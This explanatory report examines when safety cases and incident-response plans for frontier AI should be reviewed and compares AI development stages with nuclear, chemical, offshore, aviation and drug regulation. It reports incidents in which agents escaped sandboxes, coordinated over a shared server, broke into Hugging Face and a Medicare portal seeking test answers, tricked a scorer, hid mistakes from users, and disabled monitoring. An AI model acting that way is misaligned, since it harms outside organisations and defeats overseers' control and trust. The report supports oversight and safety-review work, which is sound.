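# When to review safety cases and incident-response plans in AI development

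## What is reviewed, and the stages of building a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two kinds of safety document have developed around this work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model or a training run is safe enough in a stated setting. An incident-response plan sets out how people will detect, stop, investigate and report harmful or unauthorised behaviour by a model, or misuse of it.

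Safety cases and incident-response plans both need a critical reader who did not write them. This reviewer might sit on a company committee or work for an auditor or a government agency, and the review might happen at any point from the first plans for a model to its retirement. A gate is a point at which work may not continue until a named reviewer agrees. Where to put the gates depends partly on what there is to review, which changes a great deal as the model is developed.

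### From plan to release

Work on a model starts with decisions about its design, its training data and how much computing power to use. A review at this stage can cover plans, forecasts of what the model will be able to do and perhaps a first list of hazards, but there is no model to test yet. These early decisions can still affect safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a new architecture that performs better but obscures the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Such a change would make it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning, and managers can weigh that trade-off before development starts.

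Pretraining comes next and usually takes longest. The model learns to predict large amounts of data, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A reviewer can examine the data, what the developer filtered out of it (such as material on biological weapons), the checkpoints, and the security of the computers that hold the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Tests on a pretraining checkpoint poorly predict what the finished model can do, because the model has not yet learned to carry out long tasks or use tools well. A low score on a hacking test, for example, is weak evidence that the finished model will be bad at hacking.

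In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, often with tools, and the training process rewards success. The model now acts on computers and can do damage before anyone outside the company has heard of it, and reviewers have far more to examine. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI proposed for this stage in September 2026, which an inspector could use as a checklist. They cover the task datasets, which OpenAI wants both people and AI agents to check; the graders that score each attempt; the sandboxes, or sealed environments, where the model's code runs; and the transcripts of what agents did, which are to be stored where nobody can edit them later. A reviewer of the graders would look for reward hacking, where a model gets its score by exploiting a flaw in the task. They would also check that automated graders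 have no access to the model's step-by-step reasoning, since OpenAI wants to avoid training models to evade the monitors that read that reasoning.

Evaluation, the testing of a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, runs alongside both training and use. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists tests during training, before deployment and after it. A reviewer can read the results, ask whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability, or run separate tests. The results matter most near a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development,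 even if the company doesn't plan to release it, so a test during training can change the safeguards required for the rest of the run.

Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff use the model for real work. At OpenAI, staff can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This stage gives reviewers a record of ordinary use to examine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed, in limited staff use, in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, worked further on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), added monitoring and then restored limited access. Because a model can return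 to an earlier stage in this way, a review schedule has to allow for it.

Release makes the model available to anyone outside the developer. If customers reach it through the company's servers, a reviewer can examine who gets access, which requests the system refuses and how the company watches for misuse. The company can also still withdraw the model, which is impossible once it has published the weights. Later updates, such as more training, new tools or wider access, can turn a model that passed review into a different one. To account for this, the sample safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training. Once the model has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

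OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups all of this into three stages (research, internal deployment, and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances. During training, the company cannot yet count on the model's alignment, so it relies on sandboxes and monitoring. Later, when the model has access to more, the company relies more on alignment and system-level controls. Reviewers should likewise shift their attention from whether the model can escape containment to how it behaves once deployed.

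### What a safety case contains

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the claim that the developer has to establish, which in their example is a risk of less than one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports that claim, and the scope is the setting in which the safety case holds. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, so the developer has to explain why its safety practices are enough, rather than only list them.

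A miniature case for one claim about a training run might read:

- Claim: no model in this run can exchange data with the live internet.
- Argument: the model's code runs in a sandbox, on a virtual machine, inside a cluster with a closed network perimeter, so a model would have to defeat three barriers.
- Evidence: the network settings, the log of blocked connections, and a report by a team that used the strongest available checkpoint to try to break out.
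- Setting: this cluster and these tools, for models no more capable than the checkpoint in the break-out test.

The example uses barriers that OpenAI describes for its own research systems. According to Buhl and colleagues, a reviewer checks whether the steps of the argument would establish the claim if they were true, and whether the evidence supports each step. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A reviewer could have read network settings that looked correct and missed a hole like that unless someone had tested DNS specifically. The argument's count of three barriers is also open to question, because barriers that share software can fail together.

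The simplest safety argument for a whole model is inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once the model is too capable for that argument to hold, developers can argue that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that other AI systems have judged it safe. In 2024 Anthropic sketched three candidate safety cases for models whose developers could no longer rule out dangerous abilities, including a model's ability to sabotage its own safety tests. Its researchers judged that none of the sketches fully addressed the sabotage risk and expected that a complete case could run to hundreds of pages.

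Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object to how AI researchers have borrowed safety cases from that field. Safety engineers develop the case alongside the system, from the start of development to decommissioning. AI safety cases, they argue, mostly justify a finished model at deployment because testers found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case is only used to justify a decision somebody has already made.

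This criticism seems right, and it affects when reviews should happen. Buhl and colleagues themselves want developers to sketch the argument during design and training, use the sketch to find missing safeguards, and keep the evidence as it comes in. But a reviewer can only approve a fixed text, so a living document needs a dated version for each gate, with the changes since the last version marked. It is less clear how much assurance safety cases provide. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. OpenAI said in its September guidelines, quoted by The Indian Express, that it treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

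### What an incident-response plan contains

The plan is a more practical document. In it the developer settles, before anything has gone wrong:

- what counts as an incident, and which monitors look for it
- who gets the alert, and how soon
- who may stop the work, by what means, and what happens if nobody can decide
- how investigators will get records that neither staff nor models have altered
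- whom to tell outside the company, and by when (the law sets some of these deadlines)
- who may restart the work, and on what evidence

OpenAI's practice since the summer of 2026 illustrates several of these items. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. A likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, and if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing by default matters more than the exact time limit, because it means that confusion leads to a stop. A central service, Control Room, can cut off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of the instruction (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). If Control Room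 fails, all requests for output also fail. For disclosure, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and reviewers sort it into one of three tracks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives six business days for cases that are ready to publish and twelve for those that need a minor investigation.

A safety case usually assumes that the response plan works. In one of Anthropic's sketches of a safety case, monitors watch the model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent and end any session in which strong signs appear. If that happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. Without the ability to withdraw the model quickly, the safety case would lack a central part of its argument. The response plan also depends on the safety case. Staff who know that the case relies on a sealed network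 will treat a stray connection as an emergency, when they might otherwise file it as a bug. OpenAI has connected the two in its software by requiring every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case.

A reviewer of the safety case should therefore ask how long the incident-response plan takes. OpenAI's targets add up to about an hour between a concern surfacing and a forced stop, so a case that relies on them has to show that a model could do nothing terrible in that hour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring and found that an alert would have come about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, Business Today reports. That margin is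 wide, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it already understood, and the next escape may move faster.

### Four things that go by the name of review

Notification means the developer tells an outsider what it is doing. Buhl and colleagues describe a version in which companies send regulators a safety case for each deployment, but the regulators have no power to penalise or restrict the deployment. The regulators would learn how to read safety cases before they were given authority over deployments.

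In an inspection, the reviewer examines the developer's systems firsthand. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

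Approval means that work cannot proceed until a reviewer agrees to it. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power and petrochemicals, a regulator must accept the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate a plant. In an audit after the fact, a regulator or court reads the old safety case to judge whether the developer was negligent.

Only approval requires a developer to wait before proceeding. The rest can still change what a company does, since a developer that expects a negligence claim will probably keep better records, but they don't pause the training run.

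### Who could do the reviewing

A company committee is the quickest reviewer to convene and has access to the most information. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. This process can stop a model from going ahead, but the people who decide also run the company, which has an interest in proceeding.

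A hired auditor is more independent, but the developer pays the auditor and may provide only the documents it has compiled. An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to unreleased models and internal records. OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four embedded assessors in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, they can get checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's assignment is a good example of review by claim. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion of the developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have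 not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim needs evidence from a particular part of the model's development. Apollo's work counts as inspection because it will publish two reports.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not cleared in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

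State agencies can bring expertise in national security, and a legislature can give them the power to refuse approval. So far, much of their work with developers has relied on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and learned how the system worked. CAISI's team later attacked the released version, found two new vulnerabilities, and combined them with a way of tricking the AI itself. The combined attack succeeded about half the time.

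By then the product was on the market. Evidence of this quality tends to come late, when there is a working system to attack. At the planning stage, a reviewer can still change almost anything but has little to test. Just before release, the reviewer has a finished model, many transcripts and a record of staff use, but the developer has already taken whatever risks training and internal use involved, and customers are waiting. A review schedule therefore has to settle how early a reviewer can step in and still have enough evidence to justify stopping the work.

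## At which stage the incidents of 2025 and 2026 happened

Most of the serious incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026 began before release, while a model was being trained or evaluated. The best documented is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which resulted from problems that began two months earlier.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the behaviour back to training runs in May. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which required files on the internet that the agent had no permission to reach. The agent kept looking for a way to reach them, and tried unsuccessfully to get out through a shared internal server that supplies software packages. Within a week, other agents were using the server to leave each other messages, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal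 team noticed around the same time.

The next warning came during evaluation, on 26 June, when agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the same server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. The activity continued until it brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, applied fixes and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems looking for answers to the test.

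Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. On 19 July, OpenAI had its own alert about agents attacking its infrastructure. Staff connected the two attacks the next day and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. OpenAI stopped training the main model involved on 25 July. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family that it had missed.

A review before release would have missed all of this. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability. OpenAI does sell the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a release reviewer would have looked at it with its safeguards on. In an experiment it designed after the event, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it ships with ChatGPT could make a model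 over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test.

A reviewer could have asked about the test's tasks before it ran. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A reviewer of the network would have had a harder job, because the agents used flaws that nobody knew about, but could still have asked why so much depended on one shared server. Someone reading training transcripts could have seen the behaviour develop. When OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it.

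The restart on 7 July looks like the clearest missed chance. The tests had already stopped, and a reviewer with authority over the restart would have had reason to ask what agents had been doing on that server since May. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages at the time. An outside reviewer might have missed it too, since the on-call staff had looked at some of the same evidence on 27 June and let the run continue.

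Much of this account is OpenAI's own. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises trying to form an independent view. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt describes about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes sharing an unsanctioned message board, and efforts lasting several days to trick the test's scorer. But OpenAI limited the investigation's scope to 7 to 13 July, so it left out the warnings in May and June. Fortune (2026) notes that it also left out the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

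### The Medicare breach

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that models had accessed government websites during internal training and evaluation, as the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported, citing The Guardian, in *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that it was evaluating an unreleased model, and the Ukrainian report 24 Канал's *AI-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий портал Австралії та отримав доступ до закритих даних* also places the agent in internal evaluation. The agent was therefore running before release, most probably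 in an evaluation, although Kwon's wording also allows for training.

That remaining doubt matters less for a reviewer than it might seem. The agent's task was to search the live web, so checking that its sandbox was sealed would have been irrelevant. The failure was in controlling what the agent did once it was online. Before the run, a reviewer could have asked what the agent would do if a website refused it data, and who would notice if it tried to get the data anyway.

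Nobody noticed the breach when it happened in June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a search through billions of past training and evaluation runs, according to the government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI told no one in Australia for another 29 days, then emailed a public tip-off address, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. The prime minister's office learned of the breach four days later.

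KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as explaining that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. An incident-response plan should already list whom to call when the victim is a government. A reviewer could have found that gap by reading the plan before any model ran.

### Other incidents before release

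OpenAI and Anthropic both said in the summer of 2026 that their models had hacked into real organisations or websites during standard pre-deployment tests, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed incidents months after they happened.

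Tests run by outsiders can also go wrong. OpenAI describes a third-party evaluation in which a misconfigured test environment let models reach the public internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is building new network controls for its own hacking tests. Before running such tests, a reviewer needs someone else to check the sandbox.

On 20 September, after OpenAI began hardening its research systems, one of its models in training reached the live internet through the DNS fault described earlier. OpenAI had warned in its technical report the month before that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, because small changes open new gaps. A reviewer's approval of the network before training began could have been correct when given but out of date a week later, so the relevant check for this failure is one repeated during the run.

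A network review would not have helped in some cases. OpenAI published six incidents on 16 September alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that all of them arose in training or evaluation. During training of the GPT-5.6 series, for instance, models wrote instructions into their own task summaries to hide mistakes from the user. Somebody has to read transcripts to catch that. OpenAI discovered this case on 9 July and published it 69 days later. It took 38 to 114 days to publish the other cases whose discovery dates appear in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

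Outsiders found one of the larger incidents. According to researchers cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. Fortune reports that the wiki's moderators were already deleting pages in June. The researchers published on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI later explained it hadn't considered the posts a security incident. A few days later, Nolan (2026) reported that agents had reached more sites, in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. It is unclear whether the agents on the wiki were in training, under evaluation or in internal use,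 so it is also unclear which review should have covered them. At any of these stages, a response plan that counted only security breaches as incidents would have missed this one.

### Internal use and release

Fewer of the disclosed cases come from internal deployment. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Before staff get the model, a reviewer could check whether an agent's permissions extend to the systems that monitor it.

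The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from staff and later restored is a harder case. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model retained its instructions less reliably over long sessions. Short tests would hardly reveal this, so a reviewer would have needed to check again once people were using the model.

After release, a reviewer also has to consider what customers do with the model. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 happened at this stage, because people were misusing a model the company had already released. A release review covers safeguards against misuse, whereas a sealed training sandbox would not have stopped the campaign.

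### How long discovery and disclosure took

The table covers the incidents with usable dates and counts days from each event. For Hugging Face, the count starts on 11 July, when the agents broke into its systems. Agents had been on the internet since 8 July, so an alert that day could have come in time to prevent the breach. A dash marks a step with no known date.

| Incident and start | Stage | Who noticed first | Days until OpenAI knew | Days until it told those affected | Days until publication |
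|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File uploaded to the internet so a model could cite it, October 2025 | Training or evaluation | OpenAI | 206–236 | – | 320–350 |
| Unauthorised internet access, 26 May 2026 | Training | OpenAI | About 0 | – | 92 |
| DSEwiki posts, June 2026 or earlier | Unclear | Wiki moderators, as far as is known | – | – | At least 66 |
| Medicare portal, 19 June (Australian time) | Evaluation, possibly training | OpenAI | At most 54 | 83 | 97 |
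| OpenAI's package server, 26 June | Evaluation | OpenAI | 1 | 10 (the software's maker) | 61 |
| Hugging Face, 11 July | Evaluation | Hugging Face | 9 | 9 | 5 (the attack), 10 (OpenAI's role) |

The first row combines two press accounts that appear to describe the same case. One includes the month of the upload and the other the date of discovery. News reports usually date the Medicare breach to 18 June, in American time, and OpenAI's email to 10 September, in Australian time. Those dates are 84 days apart, but the gap is 83 days when both are in the same time zone.

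Slow detection only partly explains this. OpenAI's staff knew about the May and June incidents almost at once, but agents kept using the same server. Faster alerts would not have helped unless someone was responsible for stopping the run. In the Medicare case, detection and response were both slow. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell anyone affected. It has improved somewhat since then. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

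These cases cannot be used to calculate rates of harm for each stage, because they are only the incidents that companies chose to publish or that outsiders happened to find. OpenAI warned that its six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder. OpenAI searched its training and evaluation runs, so those are the stages where it found incidents. Harm after release often comes to light by other routes, such as the lawsuits in which at least eight US states accuse OpenAI's chatbot of hurting children and giving adults dangerous medical advice. Calculating rates would also require knowing how many agents ran at each stage, and for how long.

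Models have attacked outside organisations before any release review was due, and the main model in the Hugging Face case would never have had one. A schedule with a single review at release would not cover that risk, however common or rare such attacks turn out to be.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it develops and tests its models. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His press release refers to the company's "unsafe experiments" (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any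 profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press).

No court has tested the allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* points out. OpenAI's timeline gives some support to the claim that the attack was foreseeable, since staff had seen agents get around their network restrictions in May and take over a server in June. That does not settle whether an attack on another company was legally foreseeable. Bonta's office also describes the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents, far more than OpenAI has publicly described in any detail. Bonta served a subpoena in September and says that more than six weeks later OpenAI had provided little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

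## How other hazardous industries time their reviews

Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works, oil platforms, drugs, aircraft and dangerous pathogens all step in before a product reaches the public. They differ in how much a developer must know before starting, whether work stops during the review, and how early the developer needs a workable emergency plan.

### Nuclear reactors in the United States

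The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Nearly all of those now running went through the two-step process described in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*:

1. Before construction, the company sends the NRC a preliminary safety analysis report. It covers the design so far, the site, the accidents that might happen, and the features that would prevent or limit them. NRC staff review it, an independent committee of reactor experts gives its own advice, and the public gets a hearing. The resulting permit lets the company build the plant but not run it.
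2. Before operation, the company sends a final safety analysis report with the finished design and the operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the committee review the plant again, but a hearing takes place only if somebody affected asks for one.
3. The NRC may first license the company to load fuel and test the reactor at up to 5% of its rated power.
4. For full power, the NRC must also find that emergency plans would protect people outside the site.

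The first review, for the construction permit, lets the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) object while the design is still cheap to change. The company then builds at its own risk, since the NRC can still refuse the operating licence. Before it has a construction permit, the company may also do some site preparation unrelated to nuclear safety, but it must restore the site if the NRC refuses the permit.

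Since 1989 companies have had an alternative, the combined licence, which moves most of the decision earlier. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report* requires the application to contain enough information for the NRC to reach "a final conclusion on all safety matters" that it must resolve before granting the licence. The application also lists the inspections and tests that the company will carry out on the finished plant, and the standard it must meet in each. The NRC authorises operation after checking that the plant has passed. Objectors at that stage can argue only that the plant has failed a test or will fail one.

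The NRC is now loosening many of these rules. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to let some site work begin once it has accepted an application for review, and to allow more flexible emergency planning for every type of reactor. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date for the final version. It also lists a rule, planned for the end of September 2026, to rescind the expert committee's functions. The NRC has so far kept the staged reports, and a new set of reactor rules, final since March 2026, still requires a preliminary report before construction and a final one before operation.

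### Shoreham

The Shoreham plant, on Long island in New York, had no approved emergency plan when its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), finished building it. LILCO spent 19 years on the plant, according to *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant*. In 1980, when construction was well advanced, the NRC introduced new emergency-planning requirements in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A full-power licence now required plans for the surrounding area, which normally need the help of state and local governments.

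New York State and Suffolk County refused to help, arguing that nobody could evacuate Long Island in time because it has water on three sides and its roads are crowded on an ordinary day (Los Angeles Times, 1988). LILCO finished the plant anyway in 1984, more than ten years late and at almost 75 times the original budget of $75 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. It loaded fuel in January 1985 and received a licence to test at up to 5% power that July. The evacuation dispute did not block that licence, because the NRC had changed its rules in 1982 to require a finding only on the on-site plans for low-power testing.

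LILCO wrote its own evacuation plan for the surrounding area. The NRC required LILCO to exercise the plan as well as write it, as White House lawyer Roberts told his superior in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986). The exercise had to take place in the year before the full-power licence was issued, but a court had ruled that opponents could litigate the results, and at Shoreham the litigation continued past that year. The NRC cited this problem in the Federal Register (1987) when it extended the window to two years. Later in 1987, it changed its rules again to let a utility's plan assume that state and local officials would cooperate in a real emergency.

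The NRC approved full-power operation in April 1989. Six weeks earlier, LILCO had agreed to sell the plant to a state agency for one dollar, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*. The state then dismantled it, at an estimated cost of nearly $1 billion. When the NRC approved the dismantling in 1992, the plant had cost $5.5 billion and had never run above 5% of full power, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

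Shoreham had problems besides emergency planning, including a vibration fault in its diesel generators that other plants shared, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham*. The NRC also didn't write the emergency-planning requirement until 1980, so LILCO could not have met it in the 1960s. But the shape of Long Island was already known when LILCO chose the site. An early review could not have forced the county to cooperate, but it would have revealed the disagreement before LILCO had spent $5 billion.

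The delay also put pressure on the regulator. By 1987 the plant was finished, and the NRC changed two rules in ways that helped the owner. The low-power test made things worse because it left a radioactive reactor to dismantle while the main question was still open. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* now requires American applicants to discuss emergency plans in the preliminary safety report, including their arrangements with local governments and a first estimate of how long an evacuation would take.

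### British hold points

Britain divides the work more finely. The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence. Condition 19 covers construction and condition 21 covers commissioning, the testing of a new plant before normal operation. Under both, the operator divides the work into stages where appropriate, and the regulator can require its consent before a stage starts. These hold points occur after construction or commissioning has begun, and they tend to fall at steps that are hard to reverse, such as pouring the first safety-related concrete, bringing fuel onto the site, loading it and starting the first chain reaction.

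The operator writes one version of the safety case before construction, another before commissioning and another before operation, each using what it learned in the previous stage. During commissioning, condition 21 also requires the operator to appoint a suitably qualified person to oversee the tests and assess the results. The regulator doesn't have to hold the work at every stage, so it can reserve its staff for the steps that concern it most.

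### Chemical plants and oil platforms

Under the European Union's Seveso III Directive (2012), a company planning a site with large quantities of dangerous substances must send the authorities a safety report a reasonable time before it starts construction or operation. The authorities examine the report and give the company their conclusions. The authorities must prohibit the company from using the site if its measures for preventing a major accident are seriously deficient.

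Under Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH, 2015), a company must submit a safety report before construction and another before operation. It may not begin either stage until the authorities have read the report and sent their conclusions. This is a little weaker than licensing, because the authorities don't have to certify that the plant is safe. The company must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident.

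The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases in response to a disaster that killed 167 people. On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked from the loosely sealed opening and exploded. The fire pumps could not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual control to protect divers in the water. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil towards Piper Alpha through shared pipelines because their managers were reluctant to shut down production without word from shore.

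Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster found that government inspections of the platform had been too superficial to test its safety. His 1990 report recommended that each operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations requiring this followed in 1992. Under the current regulations, from 2015, the operator of a new production platform must first notify the regulator of the design, early enough to take account of any comments. It must then submit the safety case at least six months before operations begin, and may not operate until the regulator accepts it. The 1992 rules also covered platforms already at sea, which had until November 1995 to obtain acceptance. A regulator that introduces safety cases for AI will have to decide what to do about models already in use.

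Buhl and colleagues write that safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, because detailed design rules had not encouraged companies to think through the dangers of their own systems. But a company can also write a safety case as a formality, without thinking through those dangers.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the aircraft's safety case less than two years earlier.

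The Nimrod Review, a government-commissioned report by Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, concluded that escaping fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct low in the fuselage. The hazard had developed gradually. The original 1969 design included one hot duct, a modification around 1979 added another, and air-to-air refuelling in the 1980s introduced a new way for fuel to escape. Each change made some sense at the time, but nobody had properly examined the combination.

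The safety case was supposed to find such combinations. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must already be safe, and treated the work as a documentation exercise. BAE Systems handed over the case with more than 40% of the hazards still open and a further 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft both let it through. Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the crash.

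A safety case written after the design can still be useful. On Haddon-Cave's account, the Nimrod safety case could have saved the aircraft, but the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A late case risks becoming the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn of, because everyone involved already has a working system and a reason to keep it. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

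### Drugs and aircraft

A drug's effects on people are hard to predict from its chemistry, so drug regulators don't ask for a complete safety argument at the start. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal studies, manufacturing details and a trial plan. Under Part 312 of the federal drug regulations, the trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives this application, unless the agency objects. An ethics board must also approve the trial.

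Phase 1 drug trials usually involve 20 to 80 people and look mainly at side effects and safe doses. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and tests whether the drug works. Phase 3 can involve several thousand. The FDA doesn't issue a new licence for each phase, but at any time it can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. Grounds for a hold include an unreasonable risk of injury and too little information from the company to judge the risk, so the company can't gain by leaving things out. A suspended trial may not restart until the FDA lifts the hold. If a drug may have caused an unexpected death, the company must tell the FDA within seven days.

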